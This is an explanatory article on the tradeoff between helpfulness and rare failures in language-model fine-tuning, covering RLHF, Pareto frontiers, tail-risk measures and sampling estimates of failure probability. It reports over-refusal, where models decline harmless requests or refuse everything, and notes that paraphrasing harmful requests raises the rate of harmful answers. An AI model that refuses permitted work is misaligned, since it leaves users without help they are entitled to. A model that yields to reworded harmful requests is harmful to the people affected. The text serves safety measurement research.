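# Mapping the tradeoff between average helpfulness and rare failures in model fine-tuning

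## Background: one published setting or a whole curve

Fine-tuning is further training that a developer gives a language model after it has learned to predict text from a huge general collection. Before fine-tuning, the model can continue almost any document, including dangerous ones. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them.

Usefulness and safety partly conflict. A change in training that makes a model decline more dangerous requests often makes it less useful on ordinary ones, so a developer can produce a range of models, some more useful and some safer. Usually the developer releases one of them and publishes one pair of numbers for it. The first is average usefulness, the mean helpfulness score over a stated distribution of ordinary requests. The second measures serious failures. The simplest such measure is the rare-failure probability,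 the chance that a randomly drawn request to the deployed model ends in a defined serious failure. Other tail measures include the average harm within the worst one percent of cases. The pair describes one point on a curve, and much of what people want to know about safety training depends on the rest of the curve.

### How preference training works

The standard way to fine-tune for helpfulness and safety is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with people who see a request and two candidate answers and pick the better one. From many thousands of these choices the developer trains a reward model, a language model with an extra output that gives any answer a single score. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tie the scores $r$ to the choices with this formula:

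$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. If answer A scores 2 points higher, it predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people picked tend to get the higher scores.

The developer then trains the language model itself against those scores. Researchers call the language model a policy at this stage, meaning a rule that gives each request a probability distribution over answers. Training shifts probability towards answers with high scores. Left alone, this goes wrong, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and some strange answers score well by mistake. So the developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charges the policy for moving away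 from it. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, write the objective like this, where $x$ is a request and $y$ an answer sampled from the policy $\pi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \big]$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how many times as likely each of the new model's answers is under the new model as under the reference model, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over answers sampled from the new model. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the reference model seldom gives. The number $\tau$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

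The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to some request one time in ten and a safe refusal otherwise, and the refusal scores 5 points higher. With $\tau = 1$, the odds of the harmful answer shrink by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. The query risk, which is the probability that the sampled answer to this one request is harmful, drops from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 1,300. Halving $\tau$ raises the factor to $e^{10}$ and lowers the query risk to about 1 in 200,000. With finite scores, the query risk never reaches zero, because any answer the reference model could give remains possible. This is one reason to expect this kind of training to make failures rare without ruling them out.

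A smaller $\tau$ also lets the policy drift further on every ordinary request, and the policy then follows the reward model's errors along with its correct judgements. Bai and colleagues found that reward models become less reliable at higher scores, and a policy trained with a small $\tau$ ends up at those scores. The formula is also an idealisation. In their own training, they set the penalty at 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped it entirely, since the policy never moved far enough for it to matter much.

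A developer can train a model to be both helpful and harmless by mixing helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in the data for one reward model, or by training two reward models and combining their scores. Either way, the developer has to choose how to balance the two goals, and each choice gives a different model.

### Refusals, over-refusals and judges

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about a safe dose. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a model that refused everything would be perfectly safe but useless to all its users.

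Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran into a mild version of this in 2022, in early work on helpful and harmless assistants. They found that something like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and many of their early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The tension between the two goals persists in newer models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models and found that those trained on both goals often did worse than those trained on one. Their models were small, though, and the 2022 experiments suggest that the tension is weaker in larger models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% in their smallest reward model and by only 1.5% in their largest.

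To count failures, a developer needs a judge, which is a classifier or model that decides whether each answer is a failure. The count depends on how strict the judge is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless response rate (the share of harmful test requests where the answer did not facilitate the harm) and an over-refusal rate on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The company describes its grading as deliberately conservative. Many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but also contained procedural detail. A more lenient judge would have passed some of them, and the same model would have looked safer.

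These rates also don't measure how likely a rare failure is in real use. Fable 5.1, accessed directly through Anthropic's API, had a harmless response rate of 94.67%, so it failed on about 5% of the test requests, which were written to be harmful. The chance that a random request from a real user ends in a serious failure depends on how common harmful requests are and on what counts as serious.

### Dominance, the frontier and the operating point

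When each model has two numbers, "better" needs a definition. Under the usual one, given by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a model dominates another if it is at least as good on both numbers and strictly better on at least one. The frontier, which economists and engineers call the Pareto frontier, is the set of attainable pairs that no other attainable pair dominates. Here are five invented models.

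| Model | Average usefulness (0–100) | Rare-failure probability | Failures per million requests | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| B | 86 | 1 in 5,000 | 200 | none |
| C | 84 | 1 in 5,000 | 200 | B |
| D | 75 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | none |
| E | 70 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | D |

C fails exactly as often as B and is less useful. E is less useful than D and fails more often. Anyone who cares only about these two numbers can discard C and E without deciding how many points of usefulness an avoided failure is worth. Choosing among A, B and D does require that decision, and someone running a homework helper could reasonably choose differently from someone running a chemistry service.

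Pairs of real models where neither is better on both measures are easy to find. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

A released model's operating point is its combination of usefulness and failure probability. The trained network alone does not determine this point. Anthropic measured Fable 5.1 with and without the standing instructions that precede every conversation on its consumer site. The instructions raised the harmless response rate from 94.67% to 99.53%, but they also raised over-refusals from 0% to 0.34%. The same network therefore had two operating points, and neither was better on both measures. Anthropic also released that network in two forms with different levels of safeguards, as it had done with earlier models of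 the same class. It did so again with the successor. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a single underlying model under two names, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on the version open to everyone.

### Why two published pairs cannot rank two methods

Suppose developer X reports a usefulness score of 82 and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, while developer Y reports 78 and 1 in 100,000. Assume, generously, that both used the same test requests and the same judge, and that measurement error is negligible. Whose training method is better?

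Neither pair of figures is better on both measures, so they give no direct answer. An agreed exchange rate between usefulness and failures would settle which of the two released models a customer should use. At a billion requests, X's model would produce about 100,000 serious failures and Y's about 10,000, so the customer would decide whether 4 more points of usefulness are worth 90,000 more failures. But an exchange rate would not settle which method is better, because each developer could have used its method at a different setting and released a different model. The next table shows three invented possibilities for what the two methods would achieve at other settings. The published figures, in bold, are the same in all three.

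| Possibility | Developer | Usefulness at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X ahead throughout | X | 84 | **82** | 80 | 77 |
| | Y | 82 | 80 | **78** | 75 |
| Y ahead throughout | X | 84 | **82** | 75 | 60 |
| | Y | 86 | 84 | **78** | 70 |
| The curves cross | X | 85 | **82** | 74 | 60 |
| | Y | 81 | 80 | **78** | 75 |

If X's curve is ahead throughout, Y chose a more cautious setting of a worse method. If Y's curve is ahead throughout, Y could have matched X's failure probability and beaten its usefulness by 2 points, but chose not to. If the curves cross, the better method depends on what failure probability is acceptable. Straight lines drawn between the table's entries, with failure probability on a log scale, cross at about 1 in 21,500. X's method is better for anyone who can tolerate more failures than that, and Y's is better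 for everyone else.

If Y had published an average helpfulness score of 83 and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, its released model would be better than X's on both measures. That wouldn't show that Y's method is better at every failure rate. X's method could still be better at 1 in 1,000,000, where neither developer has published a result.

### Three different curves

The obvious remedy is to publish curves, but people use "the tradeoff curve" to mean at least three different things, and a developer can measure only two of them.

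The broadest of these curves is the best attainable curve, which gives the highest usefulness that any training method, including those not yet invented, could reach at each failure probability. No experiment reveals it. Even for a fixed network, training works by small steps, and Chen and colleagues explain that with several objectives it generally settles at a Pareto stationary point, which is roughly a point where no small adjustment improves all the objectives at once. A much better network may exist far away in the space of possible networks, and the training run would not reveal it.

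New methods also keep improving on curves that might have looked like limits. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harm with an AI model's judgements based on a short list of written principles, which produced models that were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. *BSO* (2026) reports a training objective that, in tests on two small open models, improved on the pairs from several earlier methods. But in experiments with AI agents, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that training for both goals at once only gave another point on the same downward-sloping line.

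A recipe curve is more modest. The developer fixes a training recipe, varies one setting, and records the pair that each value produces. The setting might be the $\tau$ of the KL penalty, the share of harmlessness data or the size of a safety penalty. Bai and colleagues did this with their reward models, moving from all-helpfulness to all-harmlessness data in steps of 10%. At either extreme, the reward model did far worse than chance on the goal missing from its data. (They were measuring how well reward models predict people's choices, which is some distance from how often a finished assistant fails.)

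A recipe curve can include bad choices. Past some strength, a safety penalty may reduce usefulness without preventing any more failures. Those settings are dominated by gentler ones, and the developer has to remove them before calling the rest a frontier. Producing the curve also takes a lot of compute. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies helpfulness against verbosity, notes that the ordinary approach of training on mixed data produces one operating point per run. A curve with ten points would therefore take ten runs.

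The last of the three is the checkpoint curve, which consists of the best models in a finite saved set. Developers save copies, or checkpoints, during training, each with its own usefulness and failure probability. Bai and colleagues plotted series of checkpoints in *Constitutional AI*, with later training steps further to the right. A developer can pool the checkpoints from every run and recipe it has tried, discard the dominated ones, and keep the rest. This takes comparatively little work because the models already exist, though someone still has to test them. Anthropic took snapshots of Fable 5.1 at various points in training and, unless it specified otherwise, reported results for the final ones.

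A checkpoint curve consists of only a few points. It can beat any single recipe curve because it draws on several recipes, but it can also have wide gaps between points. A recipe curve has gaps too, since nobody trains at every value of a setting, but the developer knows which value to try next.

Both kinds of measured curve give only a lower bound on the best usefulness attainable at each failure rate. Developer X's released model shows that a usefulness of 82 is attainable at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but even many training runs that fall short of 85 at that rate would not show that 85 is unattainable.

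## What counts as tail safety

One axis of each curve measures serious failure, and two reasonable measures can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Here $x$ is a request and $y$ is an answer sampled from the policy $\pi$. The judge gives each answer either a yes-or-no verdict $h(x,y)$, equal to 1 for a serious failure, or a harm score $C(x,y)$ that rises with severity.

### Average cost and failure probability

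The mean harm cost averages $C$ over requests and answers:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\,C(x,y)\,\big]$$

Much safety training limits the average harm score, partly because an average is easy to work with. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses one trained model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Its first formulation requires every possible answer to be safe, but this is so hard to guarantee that the final version limits only the average harm score.

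The mean does not reflect how harm is distributed across answers. Ten thousand answers with a harm score of 1 add as much to it as one answer with a harm score of 10,000.

The rare-failure probability uses the verdict instead:

$$p = \mathbb{P}\big(h(x,y) = 1\big)$$

A yes-or-no failure rate ignores severity, both among the failures and among the cases that fall just short of the judge's threshold. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents by severity. In one example, a filter on the agent's tools reduced the yes-or-no attack success rate to zero, but one episode (2% of the test) still reached level 4 on the severity scale because the agent caused harm through a different channel.

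### Quantiles, chance constraints and CVaR

Other measures look only at the worst share of cases, written $\alpha$. The quantile, which banks call value-at-risk or VaR, is the lowest cost that at most a share $\alpha$ of cases exceed:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{\, z : \mathbb{P}(C > z) \le \alpha \,\}$$

Finance texts often label VaR by the remaining share, so their 99% VaR is the 1% VaR here. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases, and object that it ignores how serious the losses beyond that point are. VaR also misses anything rarer than $\alpha$. If safe answers have zero loss and fewer than 1% of answers fail, the 1% VaR is zero.

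A chance constraint turns the same idea into a rule. At most a share $\alpha$ of cases may have a cost above a threshold $t$:

$$\mathbb{P}(C > t) \le \alpha$$

Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) explain in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that this is equivalent to requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le t$. The rule therefore has the same gap, because it does not limit how far a model can exceed $t$ in the cases that the rule allows.

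CVaR, or conditional value-at-risk, fills that gap by averaging over the whole of the worst share:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\, du$$

If two of 100 answers have a cost of 10 and the other 98 have a cost of 0, the mean cost is 0.2. The worst 10% consists of the two 10s and eight of the 0s, so CVaR at the 10% level is 20/10 = 2. The worst 1% is a single answer, so CVaR at the 1% level is 10.

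Ties make this easy to get wrong. A common shortcut averages every cost at or above VaR. Here the 10% VaR is 0, so the shortcut averages all 100 answers and gives 0.2. Averaging only the costs strictly above VaR gives 10. The integral gives 2 because it covers exactly the worst 10% of probability, which is ten answers here. It splits an answer when necessary, so at the 2.5% level it counts the two 10s and half of a 0, which gives 8.

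The example also shows a weakness of CVaR for rare failures. At the 10% level, it is just ten times the mean. CVaR is a fixed multiple of the mean whenever safe answers have zero loss and all the failures fit inside the worst share, because that share then contains all the harm. If two models each fail once in ten thousand answers, CVaR at the 1% level ranks them as the mean does. CVaR adds information beyond the mean only if its level is smaller than the failure rate, and then the estimate depends on a handful of answers. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR is more sensitive than VaR to estimation errors, since it depends on the extreme losses that are hardest to measure.

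Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that the mean and CVaR are both weighted averages of the quantiles of cost. The mean weights all quantiles equally, while CVaR puts all its weight on the worst ones. They compare whole distributions of cost instead of picking one weighting. One model is safer in this sense if it is no more likely than the other to exceed any given level of cost. It is then at least as good on the mean, VaR and CVaR. However, many pairs of models can't be ranked this way, because each is better at some level.

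### Why a limit on the mean does not protect the tail

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove how little a limit on the mean can guarantee. They study models that receive further fine-tuning on a new task, which can damage their earlier safety training. Let $Z \ge 0$ be the damage on a randomly chosen safety prompt, $\mu$ the limit on its mean, and $t > \mu$ a level of damage that nobody would accept. Their Proposition 2.1 states that whenever $\alpha t < \mu$, there is a distribution of $Z$ with

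$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \mu \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}(Z > t) \ge \alpha$$

The proof constructs an example. Let $Z$ equal $t + \eta$ with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, with $\eta > 0$ small enough that $\alpha(t+\eta) \le \mu$. The mean stays within the limit, but the damage is unacceptable on a share $\alpha$ of prompts.

Suppose the limit on the mean is 0.01, unacceptable damage starts at 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 1%. Then $\alpha t$ is 0.005, which is below 0.01, so the proposition applies. With $\eta = 0.1$, 1% of prompts degrade by 0.6 and the rest by nothing. The mean is 0.006, comfortably within the limit, while one prompt in a hundred fails badly. (In their experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab measure damage as the fall in the log-probability of a known safe answer. On that scale, 0.6 means that the safe answer has become about 45% less likely.)

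The condition $\alpha t < \mu$ matters because a limit on the mean does give some protection. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with a mean of at most $\mu$ exceeds $t$ with probability at most $\mu/t$, which is 2% in the example. A strict enough limit on the mean could therefore protect the tail too. But to guarantee that at most one prompt in a million degrades by more than 0.5, the limit would have to be 0.0000005, which no test of ordinary size could distinguish from zero.

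Even this protection disappears when costs can be negative. Some harm models score safe answers below zero, so very safe answers offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the answer to another has a cost of 5. The mean of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe. They also tested a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe, and found that further training with a constraint on the average made it no safer. Their remedy counts negative costs as zero, which raises the mean in the example to 2.5. This stops the offsetting, but an average of the remaining costs can still hide a few very bad answers.

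Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the gap between average and tail safety in simulated robot control, a setting quite different from language models. They tested five standard algorithms that limit the average cost per episode, with a budget of 25, on three navigation tasks. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so they aren't clean examples of a good mean with a bad tail. The algorithm CPO provides a better example. On one task its mean cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

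### Rare requests and rare answers

A failure can be rare because few requests provoke it, or because the model seldom gives the bad answer to any one request. Query risk separates the two. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define it as

$$q(x) = \mathbb{P}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big(h(x,y) = 1\big)$$

and the rare-failure probability is its average over requests, $p = \mathbb{E}_x[q(x)]$.

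Two models can both have a $p$ of one in a million but fail in different ways. The first always gives a harmful answer to one request in a million, and never to any other. The second has a query risk of one in a million on every request. Someone who finds the request that the first model fails on can get a harmful answer whenever they like, and can tell other people how. The second model has no such request, but a user could get a harmful answer to any request by repeating it about a million times. A developer could repair the first model by finding and patching the request it fails on, but patching individual requests wouldn't help the second.

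Real models show both kinds of rarity. Angell and colleagues gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around safety training. When the models gave one answer per request, picking the most likely next word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. The two looked equally safe, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

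Query risk applies only to one exact wording of a question. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the same researchers estimated that Phi-4, another of the five models, had a query risk of about one in a million. When they had a separate model paraphrase the question 25 times, without trying to make it more effective, the riskiest paraphrase had a query risk of 0.19.

The highest query risk met in $n$ requests is a measure of the worst weak spot:

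$$M_n = \max_{1 \le i \le n} q(x_i)$$

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to predict, from a small test, the worst request that a deployed model will meet. It means little unless the developer also states $n$, because the maximum can only rise as requests accumulate. It is also random, since two batches of 10,000 requests will usually have different maxima. With independent requests, the chance that it passes a threshold $t$ is

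$$\mathbb{P}(M_n > t) = 1 - \mathbb{P}\big(q(x) \le t\big)^n$$

A million requests to the first imaginary model have about a 63% chance of including one with a query risk of 1. For the second model, the maximum query risk, $M_n$, is one in a million however many requests arrive. The maximum doesn't reflect any of the risks below it, so a model with one dangerous request and a model with thousands can have the same $M_n$.

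CVaR has a similar ambiguity. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that let users choose a degree of risk aversion. It computes CVaR over the sampled answers to each prompt, then averages over prompts. Its tail contains the lowest scores because it uses rewards rather than costs. Suppose one prompt in a hundred always gets an answer with a cost of 10 and the others always get answers with a cost of 0. Each prompt's CVaR equals its fixed cost, so the average over prompts is 0.1, the same as the mean. If the developer pools all the answers first, CVaR at the 1% level is 10. A developer who publishes a CVaR therefore has to say whether the worst 1% refers to answers, prompts or whole conversations.

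### A million requests a day

At a failure probability of one in a million, a million requests a day give one expected failure a day. Some days will have none and others several. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a day is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

About 37% of days therefore pass without a failure, but fewer than one week in a thousand does. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day. At the same failure probability, a billion requests would produce a thousand failures on average.

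When query risks differ, the chance of at least one failure becomes $1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - q(x_i))$. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and point out that it can be high even if no single request is risky. The formula still assumes that people keep asking the same kinds of things. If a trick that makes the model fail spreads online, more people will use it, and $p$ will rise even though the model hasn't changed.

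### Two hard cases

Suppose two models each answer a million requests. One fails mildly 1,000 times, causing 1 unit of harm each time. The other fails once, catastrophically, causing 1,000 units of harm. All other answers cause no harm.

| Measure | 1,000 mild failures | One catastrophe | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm cost | 0.001 | 0.001 | tie |
| Rare-failure probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | one catastrophe |
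| VaR, worst 1% | 0 | 0 | tie |
| VaR, worst 0.01% | 1 | 0 | one catastrophe |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | tie |
| CVaR, worst 0.01% | 1 | 10 | 1,000 mild failures |
| Chance constraint: at most 1 in 10 million cost over 100 | met | broken | 1,000 mild failures |

The table leaves out query risk and its maximum, which depend on whether the same requests would fail again. Under the other measures, which model looks safer depends on the measure, sometimes on the level, and on the cost of 1,000, which is invented. If the mild failures are insults and the catastrophe is working instructions for a weapon, many people would reject any exchange rate between them. A developer can avoid setting one, and let readers weigh the failures themselves, by publishing a separate rare-failure probability for each grade of severity. The two models' probabilities would then be 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000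 for failures with a cost of at least 1, and zero and 1 in 1,000,000 for failures with a cost of at least 100.

The other hard case is a useless model that refuses everything, which scores zero on every measure in the table if the judge treats refusals as harmless. Milder versions occur in experiments. Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned a small Qwen model on an equal mix of school maths problems and harmful examples, and compared ways to preserve its safety. The model answered about 36% of harmful test prompts harmfully with either their own method or an earlier one, SafeLoRA. But it solved 26.7% of the maths problems with their method (a figure that varied a lot between runs) and only 13.5% with SafeLoRA.

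Average usefulness is also a mean, so it can hide refusals just as mean cost hides harm. Suppose one ordinary request in 10,000 is an urgent question about an overdose, and a model refuses every such question. Its average usefulness falls by at most 0.01 points on a 100-point scale, and its measured harm doesn't rise unless the judge counts those refusals as failures.

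## Measuring the probability of a rare failure

### Plain sampling

The direct way to estimate a rare-failure probability $p$ is to draw requests at random from the ones the model will face, sample an answer to each, and count the answers that the judge marks as failures. If the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound for a test without failures:

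$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a model that gives a thousand answers without a failure probably fails less than 3 times in 1,000. To show that it fails less than once in a million, a developer needs about three million judged answers with no failures among them. A curve with ten points needs thirty million judged answers, and more to allow for the extra errors that come from comparing many models at once. Even a model that fails only once in ten million answers would fail about 26% of these three-million-answer tests by chance, because it would produce at least one failure.

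A bound on the failure rate is enough to certify a model, but plotting the tradeoff curve requires estimates, and their precision depends on the number of failures observed. The standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{np}$ of the estimate, where $np$ is the expected number of failures. Ten failures in 10,000 answers give an estimate of 0.001 and a 95% interval from about 0.00048 to 0.0018, so the upper end is almost four times the lower. (Angell and colleagues use this example too, but misprint the upper end as 0.00018, which is below the estimate.) Reducing the standard error to 10% of the estimate takes about 100 failures, which means 100 million answers for each model if the failure rate is one in a million.

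These formulas also assume a fresh request for every answer. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, or 3.13 million answers per model, but this doesn't establish the one-in-a-million bound because the answers come from only 313 requests. Suppose a model always fails on one request in a thousand and never on the others. A random set of 313 requests would include none of the failing ones 73% of the time, however many answers the developer sampled for each. Sampling many answers to one request gives a good estimate of that request's query risk, but the developer needs many requests to measure how query risk varies between them.

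### Importance sampling

Plain sampling is inefficient because nearly all the answers it draws are safe. Importance sampling instead draws answers from a proposal model, a different model that fails more often, and corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models. Angell and colleagues use this method to estimate query risk.

Write $\pi$ for the target model, whose query risk the developer wants, and $g$ for the proposal model. The query risk is a sum over all possible answers, and multiplying and dividing each term by $g$ leaves it unchanged:

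$$q(x) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,h(x,y) = \sum_y g(y|x)\,\frac{\pi(y|x)}{g(y|x)}\,h(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers sampled from $g$. So the developer samples $k$ answers from the proposal, has the judge check each, and computes

$$\hat q(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, h(x,y_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{g(y_i|x)}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the answer's probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. The developer can calculate both probabilities exactly, because a language model gives a probability for each successive piece of text, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer.

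For example, suppose only one harmful answer is possible, and the target gives it 1 time in 10,000 while the proposal gives it 1 time in 4, so its weight is 0.0004. In 500 samples from the proposal, it should appear about 125 times, and $125 \times 0.0004 / 500$ is 0.0001, the correct query risk. If the 500 answers were sampled directly from the target, most likely none would be harmful.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true query risk. This holds however unsafe the proposal is, as long as it can give every harmful answer that the target can give. How far a single estimate strays from that average depends on the variance:

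$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q) = \frac{1}{k}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim g}\big[w^2 h\big] - q(x)^2\Big)$$

In the example, the standard error is about 8% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need about 1.7 million answers to match it. Gains in practice are far smaller because real harmful answers come in many wordings with very different weights. The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal $q(x)$ and the variance would be zero, but building that proposal would require already knowing $q(x)$.

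Large weights cause the largest errors. Suppose the target also gives another harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, but the proposal gives it only 1 time in 100,000. The true query risk is now 0.0002, and the new answer has a weight of 10. About 99.5% of runs with 500 samples never see this answer, and their estimates come out near 0.0001, half the true value. The remaining runs give about 0.02, roughly 100 times the true value. The average across runs is still right, but almost every individual run is wrong, and the developer couldn't tell from a typical run.

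Angell and colleagues therefore keep the proposal close to the target. They start with a modified copy of the target that refuses less often, then blend its word probabilities with the target's and let the target finish some answers. They choose how much of each adjustment to make with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests, then use the same proposal for all of them. The method needs access to the target's internal workings, so outside testers who can only send requests to a model cannot use it.

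### How well the estimates hold up

The 10,000 plain samples per request served as a reference for the new estimates. They also show what share of the harmful requests produced at least one harmful answer for each of the five models.

| Model | One answer, most likely word at every step | At least one of 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
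| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The left-hand column is weak evidence for ranking the lower four models, because each entry represents only one to five requests. Rankings can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B began with fewer failing requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. Two models could switch positions on a curve in the same way, so a developer who publishes the share of requests with at least one failure should state how many answers it sampled.

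With 1,000 samples from the proposal, the estimates generally agreed with the reference. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and about 500 were enough to estimate a query risk near 1 in 10,000. The researchers also tested two models on 20 harmless questions likely to draw flattery and 20 likely to draw invented facts, and the reduction in samples was larger where the bad behaviour was rarer.

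However, the comparison left out every request whose reference estimate was zero, which was about 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The check therefore covers query risks only down to roughly 1 in 10,000, and agreement in that range doesn't show that much smaller estimates are right. The same researchers estimate that Phi-4 has a query risk of 5 in a trillion on one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, which is too small to confirm with any feasible amount of plain sampling.

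Their results on rewording are easier to confirm. For 100 of the requests, they took the riskiest of 25 paraphrases and drew 100 plain samples. The share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Even a perfect estimate for one wording therefore does little to predict how the model will respond to other wordings of the same request.

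*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model instead of a proposal model. The model writes many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful, then copies some in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones. It divides probability among the copies so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the combined probability of the finished answers that the judge marks as harmful. A poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

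They compared this method with that of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples for each of three kinds of harmful request. Averaged over five runs, the new method's estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, and the earlier method's by 31%, 44% and 129%. The reference probability for the last kind is based on about 25 failures, so it is uncertain by about 20%. Neither method was reliable for a much rarer failure, a toxic ending to a story from a very small model. The reference probability was 12 in a million. Across 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the best version of the new method had a mean of 13 in a million and a standard deviation of 20, while the earlier method had a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 37. Plain sampling with the same budget would have had a standard deviation of about 29, so a single run of the earlier method was less reliable than plain sampling.

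A proposal model can also become outdated when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the reference probability for one prompt from 44 to 289 in a million. With the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method gave 121 in a million, because its proposal model had seldom produced the milder stories that now counted. The new method gave about 285 in a million. A developer who used a proposal model and later adopts a stricter judge would therefore need to sample again for every point on the curve.

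Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the probability that a random input would make one particular word a model's top choice. They used tiny models with one to four layers and probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Methods that search for such inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, while a method that recombines the model's internal signals tended to overestimate. Their own method had less bias, but the overestimating one scored better when the scoring rule penalised underestimates heavily. A developer checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer an overestimate to an estimate of zero, which is much more dangerous because it makes the model look perfect. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy, which seems fair for anything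 much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Importance sampling can't reveal the risk of requests that are missing from the test. Jones and colleagues try to predict it from the requests that are present. They give each request a risk score that rises with its query risk:

$$\psi(x) = -\ln\big(-\ln q(x)\big)$$

Let $S(\tau)$ be the share of requests with scores above $\tau$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of this share:

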